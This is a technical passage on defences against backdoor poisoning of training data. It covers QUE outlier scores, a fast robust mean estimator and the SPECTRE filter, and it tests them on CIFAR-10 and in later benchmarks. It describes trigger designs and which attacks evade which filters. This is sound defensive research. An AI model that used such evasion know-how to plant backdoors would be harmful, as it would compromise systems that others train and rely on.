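Maximising ⟨U, Σ⟩ alone would put all the weight on the top eigenvector. Dong and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards spreading the weight, the von Neumann entropy

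S(U) = −tr(U log U) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d).

It is zero when one direction has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log d, when all directions have the same weight. The problem is then to maximise

α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U)

over all positive semidefinite U with trace one. The number α ≥ 0 sets how much high variance counts relative to spread. The solution takes three steps.

1. The entropy depends only on the weights. For given weights, the average variance is highest if the directions are the eigenvectors of Σ and the larger weights go to the larger eigenvalues. So the best directions are the eigenvectors.
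2. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th eigenvector, it remains to maximise the sum of αλᵢpᵢ − pᵢ log pᵢ. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one direction to another makes no difference, so the derivative αλᵢ − log pᵢ − 1 is the same for every i. Hence pᵢ is proportional to exp(αλᵢ).
3. In matrix form, U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ). The exponential of a symmetric matrix has the same eigenvectors, with each eigenvalue replaced by its exponential.

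The QUE score of a point x, with μ the mean of all points, is

τ = (x − μ)ᵀU(x − μ).

A point's score is the weighted average of its squared projections on the eigenvectors. The word "quantum" refers to the entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems because they describe a system's state with the same kind of matrix. The calculation uses no quantum physics and runs on an ordinary computer.

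At α = 0, every direction has weight 1/d, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows without limit, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector, and the score becomes the spectral score.

Neither extreme nor anything between them detects bad points in the middle of the data. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked what would happen if all outliers lay exactly at the clean mean. Each would score zero, the lowest possible score. Keeping such points is safe when estimating the mean, but a defender who wants to delete every poisoned example would miss them all.

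### A numerical example

The effect of a given α depends on the size of the variances, so implementations rescale the exponent. The backdoor defence SPECTRE uses

exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. In whitened data, the exponent is then 0 in a direction with the clean variance of 1, and α in the top direction.

Suppose the whitened data have 50 dimensions. Poisoned points making up 5% of the data are shifted by 10 along the first axis, half in each direction, and another 4% are shifted the same way along the second axis. The poisoned points otherwise look like clean ones. The mean does not move, and the variance is 6 along the first axis, 5 along the second and 1 along each of the other 48. With α = 4, the exponents are 4, 3.2 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.6, 24.5 and 1. The exponentials for all 50 axes add up to 127.1, so the weights are about 0.43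 for the first axis, 0.19 for the second and 0.008 for each of the others.

The average QUE score is 1 for clean points, 44 for the first poisoned group and 20 for the second. The average spectral scores are 1, 101 and 1, so the spectral score cannot distinguish the second group from clean points. Squared distance finds both groups in 50 dimensions, but not in 10,000 dimensions if each added dimension has variance 1. The following table gives the gap between each poisoned group's average score and the clean average, in standard deviations of the clean scores. It assumes normal data and ignores sampling noise.

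| Dimensions | Poisoned group | Squared distance | QUE score, α = 4 | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | first | 10 | 64 | 71 |
| 50 | second | 10 | 29 | 0 |
| 10,000 | first | 0.7 | 33 | 71 |
| 10,000 | second | 0.7 | 15 | 0 |

In 10,000 dimensions, the weights of the two poisoned directions are only 0.005 and 0.002. The QUE score still separates both groups because the sum of the many small contributions from the other directions varies little from one clean point to the next.

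In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divided Σ by its largest eigenvalue and used exp(αΣ/‖Σ‖). In the 50-dimensional example, this gives weights of 0.31, 0.16 and 0.011. The two versions differ far more when the poison is weak. If the largest variance were 1.06 instead of 6, the top direction would get 1.25 times the weight of a clean direction in the 2019 version, and still 55 times in SPECTRE's. SPECTRE's later version is therefore more sensitive to a faint signal, but it emphasizes a top direction just as strongly when the excess variance comes from sampling noise.

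### A mean estimator that handles many directions at once

The earlier filters may need up to d rounds, one for each direction of excess variance. With QUE scores, a single round can reduce the excess in many directions. The argument for down-weighting by the spectral score still applies. The average QUE score is ⟨U, Σ⟩, and clean points with a variance of at most 1 in every direction contribute at most about 1 to it, because the weights in U sum to 1.

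Each such step lowers the variance only along the directions that have weight in U, and another direction may then have the largest variance. Dong and colleagues address this with matrix multiplicative weights, a method from online learning. In its basic form, the method repeatedly chooses among several options and multiplies each option's weight by an exponential function of its latest gain. Its total gain is close to that of the best single option in hindsight. Here the options are directions, and a direction's gain is the variance remaining along it.

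For clean data with a variance of at most 1 in every direction, a simplified version of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Discard points that are extremely far from most others, and give the rest equal weight.
2. Compute the largest eigenvalue λ of the weighted covariance. If it is below a fixed constant, return the weighted mean.
3. Add up the weighted covariance matrices from all earlier rounds since step 2 and divide the sum by λ. Take the exponential and rescale it to trace one. The result is U.
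4. Score all points with U. If the weighted average score is above λ/3, multiply each point's weight by 1 − τ/τ_max, where τ_max is the highest score, and repeat this with the same scores until the average has fallen to a third of its value.
5. If the largest eigenvalue is now at most ¾λ, return to step 2. Otherwise return to step 3.

In the first round there are no earlier matrices, so U weights all directions equally and the score is squared distance. In later rounds, U gives more weight to directions in which the variance has stayed high.

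The proof bounds how many rounds pass before the algorithm returns to step 2. Let M_t be the weighted covariance in round t. The standard guarantee for multiplicative weights is a bound on regret, as in the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues. Here it implies that the largest eigenvalue of the sum of all M_t over T rounds is at most

2(⟨U₀, M₀⟩ + … + ⟨U_{T−1}, M_{T−1}⟩) + λ log d.

Step 4 keeps every term in the brackets at or below λ/3. Because the weights never rise, the variance never rises in any direction, so the largest eigenvalue of the sum is at least T times the final one. Dividing by T shows that the final eigenvalue is at most

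(2/3 + (log d)/T) λ.

After T = 20 log d rounds, this is less than ¾λ. For d = 10,000, that is about 184 rounds, however many directions the adversary has used. The number of returns to step 2 also grows only logarithmically, so the total number of rounds is of order (log d)², whereas the older filter may need d rounds.

The theorem applies to ε-corrupted samples of n points in d dimensions, for sufficiently small ε. With probability at least 0.99, the algorithm achieves the error rate given earlier for bounded covariance, √ε + √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors. A second version achieves the smaller rate ε√(log(1/ε)) + √(d/n) for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance. Up to logarithmic factors, both versions take time of order nd, the time needed to read the data. The best earlier running time was the smaller of nd² and nd/ε⁶, which are 10,000 and 64 million times nd when d = 10,000 and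 ε = 0.05. The first version needs only an upper bound on ε, but its error then depends on that bound.

The second version has to detect an excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), or 0.15 at ε = 0.05. Clean points contribute about 1 to the average score, so most of the total would come from them. The algorithm therefore subtracts the identity from the covariance before measuring the excess, and lowers weights only among the highest-scoring points, which hold a share 2ε of the weight. Clean points in that group can add only order ε log(1/ε), so the bad points contribute most of the group's score until the excess falls to that level.

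Guillaume Lecué and Jules Depersin found another nearly linear-time method for bounded covariance at about the same time. Their guarantee is stronger at very high confidence. In Dong and colleagues' theorem for bounded covariance, part of the sampling error grows as √(d/(nδ)), where δ is the permitted probability of failure, so reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% makes that part ten times as large. However, Lecué and Depersin's method relies on semidefinite program solvers that Dong and colleagues considered not yet practical, and it lacks the smaller error for sub-Gaussian data.

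Dong and colleagues also took from that work a simple way to remove the factor 1/ε⁶ from the earlier algorithm. If 1% of the points are bad, the method splits the data into groups of ten and averages each group. At most 10% of the averages then contain a bad point, and the variance of the clean averages is a tenth of the original variance. An estimator that works at a fixed contamination of 10% can process these averages. Its error is on the order of their standard deviation, which is √(10ε) for a contamination rate ε. This preserves the rate √ε but cannot reach ε√(log(1/ε)).

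### Computing the scores without the matrix

To keep its running time nearly linear, the algorithm must avoid writing out U. In 8,192 dimensions, U has 67 million entries and fills about half a gigabyte, and computing the exponential takes even longer than writing out the entries. The algorithm needs only the scores, which it can approximate in four steps without U. If E is the matrix in the exponent, the score of x is the squared length of exp(E/2)(x − μ), divided by tr exp(E).

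1. Draw a random matrix R with d columns and a number of rows of order log n. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, multiplying n vectors by such a matrix changes their lengths very little, with high probability.
2. Replace exp(E/2) with the first terms of its series, I + E/2 + (E/2)²/2 + …. A number of terms of order log d is enough.
3. Multiply R by this polynomial, one row at a time, to obtain a matrix A. Multiplying a row by a covariance matrix requires only the data: project every centred point on the row, then average the points with these projections as weights.
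4. For each point, compute the squared length of A(x − μ) and divide it by tr(AAᵀ).

Each multiplication in step 3 takes time of order nd. In 8,192 dimensions, if R has 50 rows, A has about 410,000 entries, instead of the 67 million in a full matrix. The approximate scores are within 10% of the exact ones, which is accurate enough for the proof.

### Outlier detection on synthetic data, text and images

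Dong and colleagues tested the score on data with known outliers. They whitened each data set, computed the QUE scores once and ranked the points by score. The theorem does not cover this shorter procedure, so the experiments are separate evidence. They measured the rankings by ROCAUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen clean point. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

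| Data | Clean points | Outliers | Source of the whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 128 dimensions | standard normal | tight clusters on both sides of the centre along k axes | none needed |
| Text, 100 dimensions | words from about 1,000 words of a Sherlock Holmes novel | words from the opening paragraphs of k Wikipedia articles | another passage of the novel |
| Images, 1,024 dimensions | about 4,500 CIFAR-10 images, red channel only | about 500 such images in k groups, each with one pixel set to a fixed value | about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 images |

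The text experiment represents each word by a GloVe vector, a list of numbers derived from the words that tend to occur near it. The image experiment resembles the single-pixel backdoor experiment but works on raw pixels, where the unwhitened spectral score had failed for Tran and colleagues. Both real-data experiments compute the whitening from a separate clean sample, which someone defending a poisoned training set may not have.

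The baselines were squared distance, the spectral score and four established methods. Two of the four are local methods. K-nearest neighbours scores a point by its distance from its closest neighbours, and local outlier factor scores it by how sparse the data are around it. The isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate a point from the rest of the data, and the elliptic envelope uses Mahalanobis distance with a robust covariance.

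On all three data sets, the QUE score had a higher average ROCAUC than both squared distance and the spectral score. Over 20 trials, the improvement was at least one standard deviation above zero for a wide range of α. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 as a rule of thumb. Hayase and colleagues kept this value for backdoor filtering, where it did at least as well as four alternatives in each of three attacks.

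On the synthetic data, QUE's advantage over the spectral score grew with the number of outlier directions, while the best α fell. All the other methods did poorly. In a calculation with 20% outliers spread equally over ten axes, each outlier lies about 7.1 from the centre and clean points lie about 11.3 from it, so squared distance ranks outliers below nearly all clean points. The average QUE score at α = 4 is about 2.2 for outliers and 1 for clean points. Nearest-neighbour distances also give the wrong order, because the outliers form tight clusters and every clean point is further from its neighbours than any outlier is. These data suit the QUE score by design, and the comparison with the four established methods rests on only three or four trials per setting because the isolation forest and the elliptic envelope were slow.

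A further test, on InternetAds, shows the opposite case. InternetAds is a standard data set of images from web pages in which the outliers, here 10% of the data, are advertisements. Dong and colleagues left the data unwhitened to match earlier studies.

| Method | ROCAUC on InternetAds |
|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.855 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Squared distance | 0.723 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
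| QUE score, α = 4 | 0.626 |
| Spectral score | 0.539 |

Individual outliers are easy to recognise in this data set. Almost all points with an average squared distance above 15 from their ten nearest neighbours are advertisements, so both local methods do well. The QUE score does better than the spectral score but worse than squared distance. It would reduce to squared distance at α = 0, so the rule of thumb α = 4 is a poor choice here. Without whitening, directions in which ordinary images vary widely also get large weights.

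Dong and colleagues also tested the fast approximation, which replaces the series above with Chebyshev polynomials. These approximate the exponential more evenly over a given range. On synthetic data with 8,192 dimensions and 12 or 15 outlier directions, the approximate scores again did better than squared distance and the spectral score.

Exact whitening would take longer than the fast scoring, so the paper also tests a shortcut that rescales only the 30% of directions in which the clean sample varies most. The resulting approximate scores still improved on the baselines for CIFAR-10 images. The shortcut reduces the large clean variances that can hide a shift from the spectral score, but it does not magnify shifts in the directions where clean data vary least.

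## SPECTRE and its test record, 2021–2026

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) is a filter for poisoned training data that combines a robust covariance estimate, whitening and QUE scores. Hayase and colleagues designed it to replace the unwhitened spectral filter of Tran and colleagues. In their main experiments, SPECTRE found nearly all the poisoned images in every attack that worked. Its results were weaker for some other pairs of labels in the paper's appendix and in two later tests by other groups.

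### The algorithm

SPECTRE keeps the overall procedure of Tran and colleagues but scores examples differently. It also deletes examples under only one label, the one it estimates to be the adversary's target.

1. Centre the representations, find the k directions in which they vary most, and keep only the coordinates along those directions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean points in these k dimensions, using the covariance and mean filters of Diakonikolas and colleagues.
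3. Whiten all points with these estimates.
4. Compute each point's QUE score with α = 4.
5. Delete the 1.5εn examples with the highest scores.

As before, the defender then retrains the network on what remains.

In step 5, n is the number of clean examples under the label and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so εn is the number of poisoned examples. The defender has to supply this number, and Hayase and colleagues supplied the true one in their tests. With 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE deletes 375, so it deletes 125 clean images even if its ranking is perfect. The factor of 1.5 is not critical. In three pixel attacks of different strengths, the share of the poison that SPECTRE found hardly changed as the number of deletions rose from εn to 2εn.

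Step 1 makes a robust covariance estimate feasible with about 5,000 images, but the k directions come from the contaminated data, and a weak poison may lie outside them. Hayase and colleagues considered finding the directions with a robust method, or learning them from one half of the data and applying them to the other, but neither change improved the results.

### How the average score selects k and the label

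No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average, but none of it in the worst case. With k = 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore choose k separately for each data set, using a rule that does not require knowing which examples are poisoned.

1. For each candidate k, run the five steps above and set the selected examples aside.
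2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the examples that remain.
3. Whiten all examples with this covariance, including those set aside, and compute their average QUE score.
4. Choose the k with the highest average.

If the filter sets aside the poisoned examples, the covariance in step 2 is close to the clean covariance, and those examples stand out when they return in step 3. If the filter misses them, the covariance includes their excess variance, and whitening levels it out.

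A calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose the clean points have variance 1 in each of 50 dimensions, and 5% of all points are poisoned and share a displacement of 10. The variance of the whole set along the displacement is 5.75. If the filter has found all the poisoned points, this direction has weight e⁴ = 54.6 relative to each of the 49 others, and the average QUE score is

(54.6 × 5.75 + 49)/(54.6 + 49) = 3.5.

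If the filter has instead deleted clean points at random, the average is about 1. In 100 dimensions, the same poison gives an average of only 2.7, because the extra clean directions dilute it. The rule therefore tends to select the smallest k that still captures the poison.

In tests by Hayase and colleagues, SPECTRE with this rule for choosing k removed 98.2% of the poisoned images on average and 87.1% in the worst case. Choosing the best k by knowing which images were poisoned would have raised these figures to 98.6% and 90.3%.

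To find the attacked label, SPECTRE repeats the search for every label and picks the combination of label and k with the highest average score. This identified the right label in every attack that had a success rate above 33%.

However, the algorithm always selects exactly one label, so it deletes clean images if nobody has poisoned the data and leaves one of them unfiltered if the adversary has targeted two labels. Clean labels also score above 1, because deleting a label's most extreme examples lowers the variance used for whitening. In the 50-dimensional example without poison, deleting the 7.5% of points furthest out along one direction raises the average score to 1.24. A clean label with heavy tails would score higher and could outscore a weakly poisoned one. In an attack with 31 poisoned images, the attacked label's score ranged only from about 1.2 to 1.6 across all values of k.

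### The main tests on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with "deer" as the target label. They used three families of attacks.

- The pixel attack is the one described earlier, here with trucks labelled "deer". In the versions with two or three pixels, each poisoned training image carries only one of them, while triggered test images carry all of them. This splits the poison into groups with different representations and makes the trigger stronger at test time.
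- A periodic attack adds a regular wave pattern to the whole truck image. The version with two patterns works like the one with two pixels.
- A label-consistent attack uses real images of deer, so a person who checks the labels notices nothing wrong. The adversary makes each deer hard for a network to recognise, either with a small perturbation or by blending it with another class using a generative network. The adversary then adds a small black-and-white patch in every corner, and the network learns to rely on the patches.

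The following table gives attack success rates for some of the pixel and periodic attacks. The last column shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE deleted.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral filter | SPECTRE | Found by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 122 |
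| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 486 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 122 |
| One wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% | 493 |
| One wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 123 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 499 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 124 |

A filter has to find most of the poisoned images to have much effect. Without a filter, 62 images with a one-pixel trigger gave the attack a success rate of 33.1%, and 31 gave it 7.5%. With 250 poisoned images, the spectral filter found 103, and the attack still succeeded 88.0% of the time using the 147 that remained. SPECTRE found 249 of the 250 (99.6%). It also deleted 126 of the clean deer images, or 2.5%. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92.5% and 93.5% throughout the pixel and periodic tests.

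The researchers also compared SPECTRE with a clustering method that divides the representations into two groups. They helped this method by specifying which group contained the larger share of poison, but the attack with 250 one-pixel images still succeeded 90.4% of the time after filtering.

SPECTRE found none of the poisoned images in any attack that used 15 of them, and it missed all 31 in three other attacks. These failures did no harm because none of the missed attacks had a success rate above 6% before filtering.

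For the label-consistent attacks, Hayase and colleagues counted the deleted images but did not retrain, because the training code they used had no retraining step. SPECTRE found every poisoned image in all 12 settings that had at least 62 poisoned images. In both perturbation attacks, the spectral filter also found every poisoned image when there were 250 or more, but it found at most one when there were 125.

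Each figure for the pixel and periodic attacks comes from a single training run, and the results suggest that chance had a large influence. In the attack with 62 one-pixel images, the spectral filter deleted 93 clean images and no poisoned ones, and the success rate rose from 33.1% to 51.9%. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause than the loss of clean images, to which Hayase and colleagues attribute such rises, because deleting 93 of 5,000 clean images raises the poison rate only from 1.22% to 1.25%. In a two-pixel attack with 125 poisoned images, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 32.5% after clustering, even though clustering had removed six of the poisoned images. Differences of 20 percentage points between filters therefore mean little in these tests. Chance is much less likely to explain SPECTRE's results, since the success rate after its filtering was at most 0.2%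 in all 18 pixel settings with "deer" as the target.

### The contribution of each step

To measure the effect of robust whitening, Hayase and colleagues ran the filter without whitening and with whitening using the ordinary covariance of all the points. Both versions kept the choice of k and the QUE score.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Found without whitening | Found with ordinary whitening | Found with robust whitening |
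|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Label-consistent, small perturbation | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Label-consistent, generative | 250 | 246 | 239 | 250 |

Robust whitening matters most for the weaker pixel and periodic attacks, where the other versions missed more than half, and sometimes all, of the poison. Ordinary whitening usually helped, but it found fewer poisoned images than no whitening in two of these attacks. In one label-consistent attack, it did as well as the robust version.

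The researchers did not retrain after these partial versions of the filter. In the attack with 250 one-pixel images, ordinary whitening leaves 47 poisoned images. In the earlier results, 31 poisoned images gave a success rate of 7.5% and 62 gave 33.1%, so some of the backdoor would probably have survived.

They also compared five values of α in the QUE score. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering.

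| Attack | Poisoned images | α = 0 (squared distance) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (spectral score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two extreme scores, the spectral score and squared distance, fail on different attacks. In the attack with 500 one-pixel images, the whitened poison is spread over many directions. The top eigenvector lies 35.7 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned means and separates the two groups poorly, so the spectral score misses 118 poisoned images. Squared distance misses only three, because the poisoned points lie far from the centre overall. In the attack with 62 images, the poison stands out in only one direction, which suits the spectral score but not squared distance.

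The differences between α = 2, 4 and 8 are small and come from only three attacks. The counts also vary between experiments. In this comparison, SPECTRE with α = 4 left 30 poisoned images in the two-pixel attack, but in the main results it left 13.

### Other pairs of labels

Hayase and colleagues say in their abstract that SPECTRE provides a clean model, "completely removing the backdoor", and in their conclusion that it succeeded in all the regimes they tested. The results in their appendix are less consistent. There they repeat the one-pixel and three-pixel attacks for nine other pairs of source and target labels, with either 125 or 500 poisoned images, for a total of 36 settings.

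In all 18 settings with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE found at least 94% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after retraining was at most 7.5%. The highest success rates came from attacks that used dogs labelled "cat", and some of those successes may be ordinary confusion between the two animals.

With three pixels, the success rate stayed above 10% in six of the 18 settings:

| Source and target | Poisoned images | Found by SPECTRE | Success without filter | Success after SPECTRE |
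|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane as truck | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| Dog as cat | 500 | 400 | 99.8% | 14.6% |
| Dog as cat | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Deer as automobile | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Frog as bird | 125 | 0 | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| Bird as dog | 125 | 27 | 59.8% | 19.6% |

The 59.8% in the last row may be wrong. In all four settings, the unfiltered success rates for birds labelled "dog" are identical to those for automobiles labelled "horse", which suggests a copying error.

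For airplanes labelled "truck", SPECTRE's true positive rate was 75%, and it deleted 376 clean images, a false positive rate of 7.5%. The remaining 126 poisoned images preserved much of the backdoor. For dogs labelled "cat", it found one of the 125 poisoned images and deleted about 187 clean ones. Deleting the same number of images at random would have caught four or five poisoned images on average, so the poisoned images must have scored lower than typical clean ones. The appendix does not state whether SPECTRE had to identify the label in these runs, so where it found no poisoned images, it may also have filtered the wrong label.

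The same type of attack with the same number of poisoned images gave very different results for trucks labelled "deer", where SPECTRE found 122 of 125. The filter's performance therefore depends on the classes involved as well as on the trigger. The spectral filter and clustering were not reliable either. For example, of 125 poisoned images of dogs labelled "cat", the spectral filter found six and clustering found two.

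Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failed cases, the representations of clean and poisoned images merge earlier in the network and are hard to tell apart in the layer that SPECTRE examines. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, running the filter on an earlier layer might help, but the defender would need a way to choose the layer.

### Two tests by other groups

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) compares several filters, including SPECTRE, in tests beyond CIFAR-10. The filters received the true poison rate but not the target label. SPECTRE deleted 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, all from the class with the highest QUE score, while the spectral filter deleted that many from every class.

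The comparison includes four established attacks. BadNets adds a small visible patch, and Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. TaCT's trigger works only on images from certain classes, and Dynamic's varies from image to image.

| Attack | Success without filter | Spectral filter: poison removed | Spectral filter: clean data removed | SPECTRE: poison removed | SPECTRE: clean data removed |
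|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 100.0% | 25.2% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Blend | 86.4% | 70.9% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TaCT | 100.0% | 97.5% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dynamic | 100.0% | 96.2% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

SPECTRE removed all the poison in the BadNets attack with almost no loss. It removed none in the other three attacks, or in two further attacks designed to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned representations.

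If SPECTRE had picked the wrong class, its removal rate would be exactly zero, because that class contains no poison. Poor scores within the right class could also produce a rate of zero, and these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Running SPECTRE with the target class supplied would show which is right. The spectral filter always covers the target class because it filters every class, but it discards between a sixth and a quarter of the clean data. A defender who distrusts SPECTRE's choice of class could also run it on every class, but would lose a similar share of the clean data.

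The other test concerns dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per label that can train a network almost as well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, considered an adversary who runs the distillation as a service. Their attack, DOORPING, keeps adjusting the trigger during distillation, and its success rate was close to 100% in most cases.

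Liu and colleagues supplied SPECTRE with the target label and equal numbers of poisoned and clean distilled images under that label, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows SPECTRE's accuracy for two network architectures, AlexNet and ConvNet, and two distillation methods, DD and DC.

| Image set | AlexNet, DD | AlexNet, DC | ConvNet, DD | ConvNet, DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 50% |
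| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| STL10 (objects and animals) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 70% |

SPECTRE's accuracy averaged 61%, and in half of the 16 cases it did no better than guessing. The results include only accuracy, not true and false positive rates. The spectral score also performed poorly, averaging lower for poisoned images than for clean ones in 11 cases.

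Liu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against their attack. But their test is weak evidence about ordinary training sets, because it violates two of the conditions for robust covariance estimation. Half of the images were poisoned, so there was no clean majority to estimate from. Their standard setting also produces only ten distilled images per label, whereas SPECTRE's original tests had thousands.

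### Newer detectors and benchmarks

Some later work on detecting poisoned examples has moved away from SPECTRE's general approach of training a network normally and then looking for unusual representations. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) criticises such after-the-fact methods and proposes confusion training. This method adds randomly labelled images during training to break the normal link between an image's content and its label, leaving mainly the link between trigger and target label. The paper reports that confusion training outperformed earlier detectors across different attacks.

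That advantage has not held everywhere. *SCR* (2026), which introduces another detector, compares older methods on three data sets. Among these methods, confusion training had the highest average detection rate on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but it detected none of the poisoned images in one attack. Every older method failed against at least one attack on each data set, so a detector that does well against a few attacks, as SPECTRE did in 2021, may still fail against others.

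Two recent comparisons include the unwhitened spectral filter but not SPECTRE. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested 12 existing defences on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class has more images than each of the other nine. The adversary relabels images from the small classes as the large class. All the attacks had success rates above 90% before filtering. The researchers used the settings recommended in the original papers.

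When the large class had twice as many images as each of the others, the spectral filter found 55.6% of the poisoned images in the BadNets attack and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the clean ones. With 100 times as many, it found 29.7% and wrongly flagged 5.3%. Its true positive rate did not exceed 62.1% in any of the ten attacks at either ratio. Against Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels correct, the rate was 8.3% at the lower ratio and zero at the higher one. The imbalance reduced confusion training's true positive rate even more, from 75.1% to zero against BadNets.

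Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to reliance on whole-class statistics, which the large classes dominate. SPECTRE also relies on such statistics and compares scores between classes to find the target label. Class imbalance could therefore affect which label it chooses, but the experiment does not test this.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) made the broadest of these comparisons in *SoK*, reviewing 183 papers on backdoor defences and running more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods. The spectral filter often preserved accuracy on ordinary images but left the attack success rate high.

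The poison rates may partly explain this poor result. Abad and colleagues poison between 0.5% and 20% of the whole training set. CIFAR-100, one of their three data sets, has only 500 training images for each of its 100 labels. If all the poisoned images receive the same label, a rate of 1% adds 500 of them, which is half of the images under that label. At 5% they make up five sixths. A filter that treats the majority under a label as clean cannot work under these conditions, with or without robust whitening.

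Abad and colleagues also found that over 73% of the defences in their review had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or the even simpler MNIST digits, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. SPECTRE's original tests also used CIFAR-10, with a single network architecture.

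## How many examples per class a robust covariance needs

SPECTRE's main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. For their covariance estimate, Hayase and colleagues cite a theorem that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved for their covariance filter. The theorem requires far more points, on the order of d²/ε² multiplied by a power of log(d/ε). With 250 poisoned images, ε is about 0.05, so d²/ε² is about 6.7 billion for representations with 4,096 dimensions. If we ignore the constant and the logarithms, 5,000 points are enough for only three dimensions.

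SPECTRE reduces the number of dimensions before estimating anything, but it still needed at least 85 against one attack, so the theorem does not cover the defence as Hayase and colleagues ran it. By the same rough count, even the mean filter, which assumes a known covariance and needs only on the order of d/ε² points, could handle at most twelve dimensions.

### Accepting a larger error

The sample size is so large because the theorem guarantees a small error, of order ε log(1/ε), or about 0.15 at ε = 0.05. The adversary has little to do with this requirement. Li and Ye point out that a relative Frobenius error of order ε requires order d²/ε² samples even if all the data are clean. With n samples and a corrupted fraction ε, the best possible error is of order ε + d/√n, where d/√n is ordinary sampling noise.

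A defender who accepts an error η larger than ε therefore needs only about d²/η² points to control the noise. For η = 0.15, 5,000 points are enough for about ten dimensions, and for η = 1 they are enough for 70. The theorem itself allows some of this relaxation, because a sample with 5% corruption also has at most 20% corruption. A defender can therefore apply the theorem with ε = 0.2, provided that it covers corruption rates that high. The rough count then allows 14 dimensions, and ε log(1/ε) rises to 0.32.

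The table shows sampling noise alone, for 5,000 clean normal points with a true variance of 1 in every direction. The last column uses the approximation (1 ± √(d/n))² for the largest and smallest variances in the sample.

| Dimensions | d²/ε² at ε = 0.05 | Relative Frobenius error | Range of estimated variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,600 | 0.04 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 0.28 | 0.88 to 1.13 |
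| 55 | 1.2 million | 0.78 | 0.80 to 1.22 |
| 100 | 4 million | 1.4 | 0.74 to 1.30 |
| 4,096 | 6.7 billion | 58 | 0.01 to 3.6 |

In 55 dimensions the Frobenius error is large, but it is spread over many directions, and no single variance is off by much more than 20%. Whitening can tolerate that if the poisoned group is far from the clean one. In 4,096 dimensions, some directions have an estimated variance close to zero, so whitening would inflate their variance about a hundredfold.

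For clean d-dimensional data, on the order of d samples are enough to estimate the covariance with moderate relative error in every direction. Achieving this accuracy with so few samples is difficult when some of the points are corrupted.

### Samples against computing time

With unlimited computing time, on the order of d samples are still enough. Chen, Gao and Ren's depth-based estimator achieves this, but its running time is exponential in d. The efficient methods described earlier all use on the order of d² samples or more.

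A small example shows why extra samples are needed. Suppose the clean data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 0.25. An adversary places 5% of the points at +3.9 or −3.9 along that direction, half on each side, and makes them match the clean data in all others. The total variance along that direction is now about 1, and the mean and third moment are both 0, as for a standard normal distribution. The ordinary covariance is approximately the identity matrix, so it does not reveal the poisoned direction, and it overstates the clean variance there by a factor of four.

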